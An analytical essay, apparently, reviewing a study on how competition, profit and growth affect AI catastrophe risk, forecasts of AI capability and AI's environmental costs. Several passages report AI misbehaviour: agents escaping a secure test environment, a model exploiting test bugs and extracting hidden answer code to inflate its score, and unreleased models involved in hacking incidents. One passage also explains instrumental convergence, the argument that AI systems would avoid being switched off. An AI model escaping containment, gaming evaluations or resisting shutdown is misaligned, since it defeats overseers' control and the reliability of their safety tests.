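OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their safety commitments with competitors in mind. In April 2025 OpenAI said in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models, that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do this only if it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short, partly because it saw little use in stopping while others carried on. This is the best evidence for the study's claim, because the companies themselves give their rivals as a reason.

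Testing times have also shrunk. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, instead of the months they once had. Faster tests aren't always worse, since developers now automate much of the work, but some dangerous behaviour takes time to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a company may lose customers to a less cautious competitor if it delays a release for more testing. It also finds little evidence on whether companies' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

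In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review shows that safety work is lagging behind, but not whether competition is the cause. Nobody yet knows how to rule out misalignment with confidence, so even a company with no rivals would have this problem. Anthropic also gave an outside critic access to unpublished evidence, which would be surprising if it cared only about winning.

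A month later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer think their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, but so far the companies have not released the models.

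AI developers have made other costly choices that they would not make in a pure race to the bottom. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the main training of a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI has adopted requirements that could slow its releases. In September, according to a Fortune headline, OpenAI paused training for a second time after its AI agents escaped from a secure test environment.

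But a company can still use a model that it keeps from its customers, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mills writes that unreleased models were also behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

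### When the market rewards caution

Competition doesn't always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems as factors that can change its effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) illustrates how this could work with travel agencies that all run their chatbots on one supplier's language model. A chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking loses the agency money and damages the agency's reputation. An agency that trains its chatbot better has lower costs and can take business from the others, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than they would if they were maximising the whole industry's profits.

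The supplier has weaker reasons to be careful. In Tsoy's main model, it doesn't pay for accidents, and its negotiated fee gives it only part of the benefit of its safety work, so it may spend too little on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic are in roughly this position when they sell models to other businesses, though they also have their own customers and reputations to protect. For example, OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days of releasing it.

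The risk of being found out can also remove the advantage of ignoring safety. In the race model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), firms share a market in proportion to their speed, but a firm that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing. Suppose ignoring safety makes a firm twice as fast. Against a careful rival it takes two thirds of the market, but a 25% chance of being found out reduces its expected share to a half, which is what it would get by being careful. This calculation leaves out the cost of the precautions and the prize for finishing first, both of which favour the reckless firm.

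These incentives work best for accidents that are frequent and fairly small. Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks. A company can't lose more than everything it has, so once an accident is large enough to bankrupt it, further harm doesn't increase the threat from lawsuits and lost customers. The market therefore gives companies good reasons to stop their chatbots from insulting people, but much weaker reasons to prevent the disasters that O'Neill and his co-authors fear most.

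### The lawsuit over slowing down

If each company would slow down provided the others did, an agreement seems the obvious answer. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Pachocki later wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

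When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers across the country, as reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and that they largely coordinated this on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and the heads of the other companies publicly agreed. Agreeing with an essay is very different from agreeing to hold back products, but the suit gives companies another reason to be careful about discussing such a deal.

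The plaintiffs don't object if a company decides to slow down by itself, but slowing down alone achieves very little. If one of the two developers in the worked example went back to total safety while its rival stayed at 0.625, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to about 20%, and the chance of disaster would fall only from 37.5% to about 30%. In Gan's model, too, a single company's restraint leads its rivals to slow down only partly.

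Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the work needn't wait for one. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude.

The dispute partly supports the study's account of the economy, because the lawsuit treats slower AI progress as a loss to consumers without accounting for the risk that a slowdown might avoid. But the companies may need only a small change. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that policymakers already have the tools to allow cooperation on safety.

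### Racing for power

Governments have their own reasons to race. The Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead of China, and Donald Trump has rejected the calls for regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival. The OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao had a similar worry, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs without needing to make a profit.

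Rivalry between states could be more dangerous than rivalry between companies. Suppose three companies compete with an enmity of 0.4 and *μ* = 1. By Armstrong's formula, the chance of disaster is about 17%. Now suppose two governments take over AI development, and each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster rises to 50%, even though there are fewer competitors and no profits. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a difficulty with nationalising AI development, an option O'Neill and his co-authors suggest, because removing the profit motive doesn't help much if a more bitter rivalry replaces it.

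The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an example of a state pushing a company to be less cautious. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The dispute was about how the military uses AI, not how fast companies develop it, but Anthropic could have given in if it had cared only about the contract.

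The profit motive and rivalry with China are hard to separate completely. Axios calls the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and private investors are paying for much of it because they expect a return. Without that prospect, American companies would have far fewer chips to race with. Rivalry with China then gives politicians a reason not to let those companies slow down. To address the profit motive, the study's roadmap proposes replacing profit-seeking companies with democratic or non-profit ones. It also recommends developing AI internationally, but to remedy unequal power between countries, and it doesn't explain how two military rivals would agree to do so.

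## How much growth could AI bring, and does faster growth raise the risk of catastrophe?

O'Neill and colleagues think society will underestimate AI, because people expect linear change while AI improves exponentially. They also warn that AI could bring explosive economic growth, and they expect existential risk to be higher in an economy that pursues such growth. This reasoning depends on how fast AI is improving and how much of the improvement turns into output. It also assumes that pursuing faster growth increases the danger, which some economists dispute.

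### Fitting the curves

Anything that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. The researchers take the logarithm of each AI measure, fit a straight line to it by least squares, and turn the slope *β* into a doubling time:

*T = ln 2 / β*

The length of task that AI models complete with 80% success doubled about every 207 days, or 6.8 months, based on data for 32 models from 2019 to November 2025 (ln 2 divided by a slope of about 0.00335 a day). The computing power that developers use to train the leading models doubled faster, every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024.

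With a doubling time of seven months, task length grows about 3.3-fold each year and roughly 1,250-fold over six years (72/7, or 10.3, doublings). The researchers therefore conclude that AI will be "over 1000 times as capable" within six years. Their 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 6.0 to 7.8 months, so uncertainty in the fit alone puts the six-year increase anywhere from about 600-fold to 4,100-fold.

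The study's chart of doubling times also makes exponential growth look more widespread than it is. The researchers started with 298 data series, kept the 158 that passed several tests, including a reasonable fit to an exponential curve, and picked twelve to display. The tests excluded any series that was flat or falling. Even among the twelve, total private investment in AI, AI patents and new industrial robots in China grew more slowly than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

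### What a longer task means

The task data come from METR, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. An AI model tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results to estimate the model's chance of success at each task length. The length at which this chance is 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. Task length is measured in human time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task.

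A thousandfold rise from a five-hour horizon would take it to 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. That would be an enormous change, but it wouldn't mean that AI had become 1,000 times as capable, just as a surgeon who can perform a ten-hour operation isn't ten times as capable as one who can perform a one-hour operation.

Doublings of the time horizon aren't all equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. By METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 214 minutes, so roughly half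 the doublings between them fell in the easier range below 30 minutes.

METR also warns that, unlike most jobs, its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. The human completion times are those of a newcomer with no knowledge of the project. O'Neill and his co-authors admit that the trend may not apply to real-world work, but "1000 times as capable" is still a stronger claim than the measure can support.

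### Time horizons in 2026

The horizons have grown faster than the study's curve since its data ended. After METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time varied considerably with the starting year. The last column of the table below extends each trend for six years.

| Models included | Doubling time of 50% horizon | Rise over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 2,300 times |
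| Since 2023 | 131 days | 110,000 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 28 million times |

A 28-millionfold rise is too implausible to plan for, and the forecast depends too much on the starting year to be a good guide to 2032. Part of the recent acceleration also comes from METR's choice of new tasks, which lowered its estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

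Cheating makes the newest models even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider either number robust.

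In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this forecast was much too conservative.

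Progress is weaker where a computer can't check the answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on ordinary office tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

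Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, models complete tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The METR-style estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the tasks that employees give to models may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the measured lengths. Even so, the gap is too large for METR's curve to serve as a forecast of what AI will do for a typical business.

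### AI that speeds up AI research

The highest growth forecasts depend on AI taking over much of the work of inventing things, beginning with better AI. There is now some evidence of this. The central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that capabilities at the company are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. METR thinks AI's own research work probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

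*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) finds strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. It treats separately the conclusion that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. For that to happen, extra AI researchers would have to keep producing better AI even if the supply of computer chips stayed the same. Researchers need chips to run experiments, so a shortage could slow progress. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage would already have stopped progress, but a shortage could still do so later.

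Results like these have led forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner. O'Neill and colleagues note that the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by April 2026. In November the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used to set up the race model, said AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Naam thinks such forecasts extrapolate from benchmarks that are too far from real work. The evidence for faster research inside one company is better than Naam's comparison suggests, but it doesn't show how quickly a hospital or a building firm could use the results.

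### Five paths for income per head

The study uses five publications to construct paths for world GDP per head. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years. He multiplies the share of work that AI will affect in that time, about 5%, by an average cost saving of about 14%. The investment bank Goldman Sachs assumes wider adoption and estimates a 7% rise in output over ten years.

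Korinek and Suh assume that machines learn to do every task. Today, an economy that builds more machines soon runs short of workers to operate them. If machines can do that work too, the economy can keep reinvesting its output in more machines, and growth settles at 18% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI to automate AI research and push growth to 30% or more by the end of the decade. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence would kill everyone.

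The table shows the growth rates that O'Neill and his co-authors assign to each, and where they lead by 2050.

| Scenario | Growth in income per head | Income in 2050 (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 2.07% a year | 1.67 |
| Modest growth (Acemoglu) | 2.19% a year | 1.72 |
| Widespread adoption (Goldman Sachs) | 2.74% until 2035, then 2.07% | 1.78 |
| Baseline AGI (Korinek and Suh) | Climbs to 18% by 2045 and stays there | About 15 |
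| Intelligence explosion (Aschenbrenner) | 15% in 2027, then 30% a year | About 490 |
| Human extinction (Yudkowsky and Soares) | As baseline AGI until 2030, then nothing | 0 |

The two cautious forecasts hardly differ from a forecast without AI, while in the other growth scenarios the average person would be 15 or 490 times as rich. The study attributes this gap to AI researchers expecting AGI when most economists don't. The cautious estimates also account only for the abilities of models from around 2023.

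Recent data can't yet settle the matter. Axios reported that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and linked part of an upward revision to investment in AI. But output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Building data centres adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive. More importantly, all five paths have world income per head growing by 2% to 3% in 2026. They separate in 2027, when growth jumps to 15% on the intelligence explosion path but reaches only about 3% on the baseline AGI path.

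The extinction scenario counts against the claim that growth itself is the danger. Income per head rises only about 20% between 2025 and 2030 before everyone dies, whereas in the intelligence explosion scenario it grows by 30% a year for more than two decades and humanity survives. In these scenarios, growth and extinction are both possible effects of advanced AI, so one doesn't have to cause the other.

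### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, treats the choice as a gamble in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2023). Society uses AI for *T* years. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate *g* and brings a chance *δ* of human extinction. Society then stops, and the survivors keep the consumption they have reached. With *u* for the wellbeing that a person gets from consumption and *c₀* for consumption at the start, expected wellbeing is:

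*W = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))*

It is highest when society stops at the point where

*v(c) = g/δ*, with *v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))*

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States. If *g* is 10% and *δ* is 1%, another year of AI adds a tenth of a year's consumption and carries a 1% chance of losing the equivalent of six years' consumption, so society should go ahead. As people get richer, *v* rises because their lives become worth more relative to further consumption, and society should stop when *v* reaches 10.

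How long society uses AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, society uses AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society stops after about four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

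The same two assumptions imply a limit on the risk worth taking in each of the study's growth scenarios. The table compares income in 2050 with what it would be if the past trend continued, ignoring the years in between, and shows the one-off chance of extinction at which the extra income stops being worth the risk.

| Scenario | Each doubling adds the same | Each doubling adds half as much |
|---|---|---|
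| Modest growth | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Widespread adoption | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline AGI | 25% | 7.7% |
| Intelligence explosion | 47% | 8.5% |

In the right-hand column, even infinite income wouldn't justify a risk above 8.6%. This result fits the view of post-growth economists that extra consumption does little for people who have enough.

The answer would change if AI also helped people live longer. Jones considers this case, in which the benefit is worth far more to a rich person than a bigger house. If AI halved the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, and people discounted the future by 1% a year, a life would be worth a third more. That would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if consumption didn't grow. O'Neill and his co-authors also want AI to improve health, so a post-growth society could be tempted to accept such a risk too.

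### What AI researchers expect

Applying Jones's limits requires an estimate of the risk. O'Neill and colleagues use a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about two thirds of whom thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. They also report that 38% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, which is the lowest of the survey's figures. Depending on the question's wording, that share ranged from 38% to 51%, and the median estimate was 5% or 10%.

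These estimates deserve some caution. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the answers can hardly both be right. Expertise in building AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 0.38%.

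A newer and much smaller survey helps explain the disagreement. In 2025 Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about catastrophic risk, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about it. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Some experts may give low estimates because they have good replies to such arguments, and others because they have never heard them.

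On either of Jones's assumptions, a 5% risk of extinction would be unacceptable for the growth Goldman Sachs expects but acceptable for the growth Korinek and Suh describe. So the two sides of the AI debate could agree about the danger and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because they expect different amounts of growth. Respondents to Grace's survey also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

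### When faster growth is safer

Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argue in "Existential Risk and Growth" (2024) that faster progress can lower the total risk. They start from a world that already has dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons, whereas Jones assumes that a society without AI is perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, stopping progress has its own risk, which adds up for as long as the danger lasts.

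In their model, the chance of catastrophe each year is

*δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β*

*A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of potential consumption that society keeps instead of giving up for safety, so consumption is *A × x*. The constant *δ̄* sets the overall level of danger, *α* is how strongly technology adds to it, and *β* is how strongly giving up consumption reduces it.

If *α* = 1 and *β* = 2, and technology doubles while society cuts the share it consumes from 90% to 60%, the yearly risk falls by 11%. Technology alone would double the risk, but the lower consumption share multiplies it by four ninths. Consumption still rises by a third. Aschenbrenner and Trammell expect a richer society to make this choice, because a little extra consumption matters less to it and it has a better future to lose. Risk therefore rises at first and later falls as technology advances, so faster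 progress ends the dangerous period sooner.

Faster growth can lower the total risk of catastrophe even if nobody spends anything on safety, because it shortens the dangerous period. Suppose the world has a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe until technology is ten times as advanced. Reaching that level takes 115 years at 2% growth, with a 68% total chance of catastrophe, compared with 58 years and a 44% chance at 4% growth.

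This assumes that the danger comes from the level of technology, as it does with a stock of nuclear weapons. But AI's danger may come largely from the speed of development, since testing takes time. Suppose the speed of development adds a separate yearly risk, which is 0.25% at 2% growth and quadruples whenever the growth rate doubles.

| Growth in technology | Years in danger | Chance of catastrophe, level only | Chance of catastrophe, level and haste |
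|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 115 | 68% | 76% |
| 4% | 58 | 44% | 68% |
| 8% | 29 | 25% | 76% |
| 18% | 13 | 12% | 93% |

In this invented example, a small acceleration can reduce risk even though a much larger one greatly increases it. The argument for speed therefore doesn't automatically apply to an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that acceleration can increase total risk if it adds enough danger directly or if policy fails badly enough.

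### What a post-growth economist could reply

The study cites neither model, but one good reply to both is that they assume somebody chooses the right amount of safety for humanity as a whole. AI companies in a race choose for themselves, and Armstrong and colleagues' formula shows how they can end up with less safety than any of them wants. A richer society therefore won't necessarily spend more on safety research, even though it can afford to.

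Post-growth economists would also question the idea that consumption has to come from growth. Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond!*, complains that mainstream growth theory avoids explaining why sustained growth is desirable, and says that growth's costs may come to exceed its benefits. In Jones's model, AI is the only way to make people better off, but much of the gain to the poor could come from sharing existing output, which carries no risk of extinction. This argument is strong for rich countries but weaker for the world as a whole, where average income is much lower and billions of people still can't meet their essential needs.

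Aschenbrenner and Trammell could answer that a society without growth would have less to spend on safety. Naudé also describes the economist Hans Christoph Binswanger's claim that a capitalist economy must either grow or shrink. If that is right, ending growth without changing anything else could bring a long crisis, in which safety research would be easy to cut. A post-growth economist would say this is a reason to change the system, but that would take time, and AI companies would still be racing in the meantime.

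The best reply is that different technologies can advance at different speeds. Aschenbrenner and Trammell use one number for all technology, so a slowdown in their model delays vaccines and safety research along with dangerous AI. Post-growth economists want societies to adopt technologies selectively, and a government could slow the training of the most powerful models while it paid for more safety research. But it could do this whether GDP was rising or falling. Zero growth wouldn't be enough to prevent dangerous AI, because a shrinking car industry could offset a booming AI industry in GDP while the models became more dangerous.

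## Would AI-driven growth break environmental limits?

The study argues that AI-driven growth increases resource use until it breaks environmental limits, because producing more takes more energy and materials. Better technology reduces the amount needed for each product, but it also makes products cheaper, so people buy more of them and some or all of the saving disappears, which economists call the rebound effect. If growth is explosive, O'Neill and colleagues write, the result "could be catastrophic for the environment".

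Humanity had already crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries before AI used much electricity, so AI didn't cause most of the breaches. But it could make getting back within the boundaries much harder.

### When efficiency saves energy

Suppose engineers double the efficiency of computing, so that each calculation takes half as much electricity, and the price of computing also halves. The effect on total energy use depends on the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, which measures how strongly people respond to a lower price. If *ε* is constant, halving the price multiplies the amount of computing by 2^ε. Each calculation takes half the energy, so:

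*energy after / energy before = 2^ε / 2 = 2^(ε − 1)*

| Elasticity | Computing | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | Down 50% |
| 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% |
| 1 | Up 100% | No change |
| 1.5 | Up 183% | Up 41% |

If the elasticity of demand is below one, efficiency saves energy, but less than it would if demand stayed the same. If it is above one, efficiency increases energy use. This is called Jevons' paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient engines had increased the use of coal. The study implies that this is the normal outcome, but it depends on the product. For example, few people would drive twice as far if their car used half as much fuel.

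The example also assumes that the price halves, which is far from certain. A leading AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, according to *Key questions on energy and AI*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency. Spread over five years, the midpoint of $45,000 comes to $9,000 a year. Using one kilowatt of power non-stop for a year costs about $880 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A chip that used half the electricity but cost the same to buy would therefore make computing only about 4% cheaper. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, energy use would fall by almost half.

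Better software can produce a much larger rebound, because it reduces both the chips and the electricity a task needs. A power shortage can also cancel the saving, because a company waiting for a bigger grid connection will probably use more efficient chips to do more computing with the electricity it already has.

### Does demand for reasoning have a ceiling?

Earlier gains in computing efficiency did not lead to a large rise in energy use. Between 2010 and 2018, the amount of computation in data centres grew by 550% while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, credit this partly to better technology and partly to saturation. People have limited time to watch videos or search the web, so demand for each new service eventually slowed.

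Wiesner and his co-authors think reasoning models could be different. These models work through a problem in steps before they answer, and with more computing they can try more approaches and check more of their work. Developers can also use more computing to train them by trial and error, without waiting for people to write more text. Any savings from efficiency can go into longer reasoning. The researchers expect this to happen even if hardware becomes another 10 times as efficient and software 1,000 times.

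AI agents remove another limit, because they can keep working when nobody is waiting for a reply. Agentic tasks, reasoning and video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, according to the IEA.

But economics can limit demand for a technology even when there is no technical limit. Customers will stop paying for extra reasoning when a slightly better answer is worth less to them than the computing it takes. Investors can also lose patience, and the IEA found that they became more cautious about AI spending in late 2025. Wiesner and colleagues' claim that efficiency alone doesn't guarantee lower energy use is better supported than their claim that demand is "virtually unbounded".

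Recent data fit the paper's argument but don't prove it. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If the tasks had stayed the same, a tenfold efficiency gain would mean that AI performed 15 times as many of them. If a tenfold fall in price had caused all of this growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about 1.2, slightly above the level of 1 at which efficiency gains start to increase energy use. But the models also improved and people gave them harder tasks, so much of the growth would probably have happened without any rebound.

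### Electricity and water

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, just over 1.5% of the world's total. Its main projection was 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the total, with AI-focused centres using 465 TWh. In November, Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gave roughly 1,000 TWh under the agency's Stated Policies Scenario. Estimates of current use also differ. A report covered in IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) put it at 447 TWh in 2025 and 565 TWh in 2026.

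An increase in data centre electricity use from 485 to 950 TWh over five years averages about 93 TWh a year. Renewable output will grow by around 1,000 TWh a year over the same period, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. The growth in clean power can therefore supply the new data centres with most of it left over. But clean electricity used by a data centre can't replace coal elsewhere, and many American developers plan to burn gas on site because grid connections take too long.

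The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be only about 2% of emissions from the electricity sector. Making the hardware and buildings adds further emissions, which may account for 30% to 50% of AI computing's lifetime carbon footprint, according to *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, the companion review by Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill.

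Water use is harder to measure, partly because companies disclose so little. One estimate in the review is that 84% of the use of leading language models involves models with no environmental disclosure. The review also cites a projection that AI will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water a year by 2027. That is between 0.1% and 0.2% of the roughly 4,000 billion cubic metres that people withdraw worldwide, and some of that water returns to rivers after use. But a large data centre can still strain the water supply of a dry town, and developers often build in places that are already short of water.

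These figures don't support the idea that data centres alone will push the planet over its limits by 2030. The study's argument depends much more on how AI affects the rest of the economy.

### Why narrow studies look rosier

Researchers have mostly studied other questions. Of the 1,291 studies in the review, 523 concern the environment, and 82% of these are positive about AI. Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill sort the environmental studies by the level at which AI's effects arise.

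| Level | Example | Share of studies | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Electricity for training a model | About 31% | 69% |
| Application | Software that runs a power grid | 58% | 92% |
| System-wide | Rebound, or changes in what people buy | 11% | 53% |

The measured effect of AI on fuel use can depend on the level at which it is studied. In a hypothetical example, a delivery company uses AI to plan better routes and burns 10% less fuel per parcel. An application-level study would count this as a success. But if the company then lowers its prices and delivers 15% more parcels, its total fuel use rises by 3.5%. If the extra parcels come from a less efficient rival, the companies' combined fuel use could still fall. Only a wider study could distinguish these cases, and it would also have to count the AI's electricity use.

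Engineers also tend to study tools designed to save energy. The review found no application-level study that explicitly assessed whether AI strengthens polluting industries such as fossil fuels, even though oil companies can also use AI to optimise production.

The large number of application studies doesn't explain all the optimism. If each level had equal weight, 71% of the results would still be positive, and even among system-wide studies, a narrow majority are positive. Counting positive studies also doesn't measure the size of the effects, so one large rebound could outweigh fifty small savings, or the other way round.

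The evidence for the pessimistic view is also thin. Only about 58 of the 523 studies are system-wide. Of those, 31% (about 18) deal with rebound, and another 40% examine changes in consumer behaviour, such as buying more because of personalised advertising. Most system-wide studies are conceptual, so they explain how AI could increase resource use without measuring whether it has. The main search also ended in December 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

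The IEA has since tried to estimate some of the wider effects. Using economic modelling by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it assumes that AI raises world GDP by 1.3% to 3.8% above its expected level in 2035. Energy demand would then rise by 0.9% to 2.6%, less than GDP, because most of the extra growth would be in services and in rich countries. The table compares this with the agency's other estimates for 2035, in exajoules (1 EJ is about 278 TWh).

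| Effect of AI | Energy in 2035 |
|---|---|
| Electricity for all data centres | 2.5 to 6 EJ |
| Extra economic growth | 6 to 19 EJ |
| Savings from known uses of AI, if adoption is very wide | About 14 EJ less |

The extra growth could use more energy than all the data centres, which supports an important point made by O'Neill and his co-authors. But the possible savings are just as large. The IEA warns against adding these numbers together, because the savings require rapid adoption and could themselves cause a rebound in energy use.

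### Can output grow while its impact shrinks?

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* describes decoupling economic activity from its environmental impact as difficult. Decoupling is relative when GDP grows faster than resource use or emissions, and absolute when GDP grows while they fall.

The paper's main evidence is a 2020 review of 835 studies by Helmut Haberl and colleagues. Relative decoupling was common for materials and greenhouse gases, but absolute decoupling was rare. The review concluded that the decoupling rates observed so far could not produce the large, rapid cuts that climate targets require, and that policies to reduce consumption were needed alongside efficiency gains.

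Absolute decoupling has become more common since then. In 2025, the Global Carbon Budget, an annual assessment by climate scientists, counted 35 countries that had cut their emissions over the previous decade while their economies grew, about twice as many as ten years earlier. Energy demand per person in advanced economies has also fallen, by 15% since the mid-2000s, while GDP per person has risen by a quarter, according to the IEA. This is partly, but not entirely, because some factories moved abroad.

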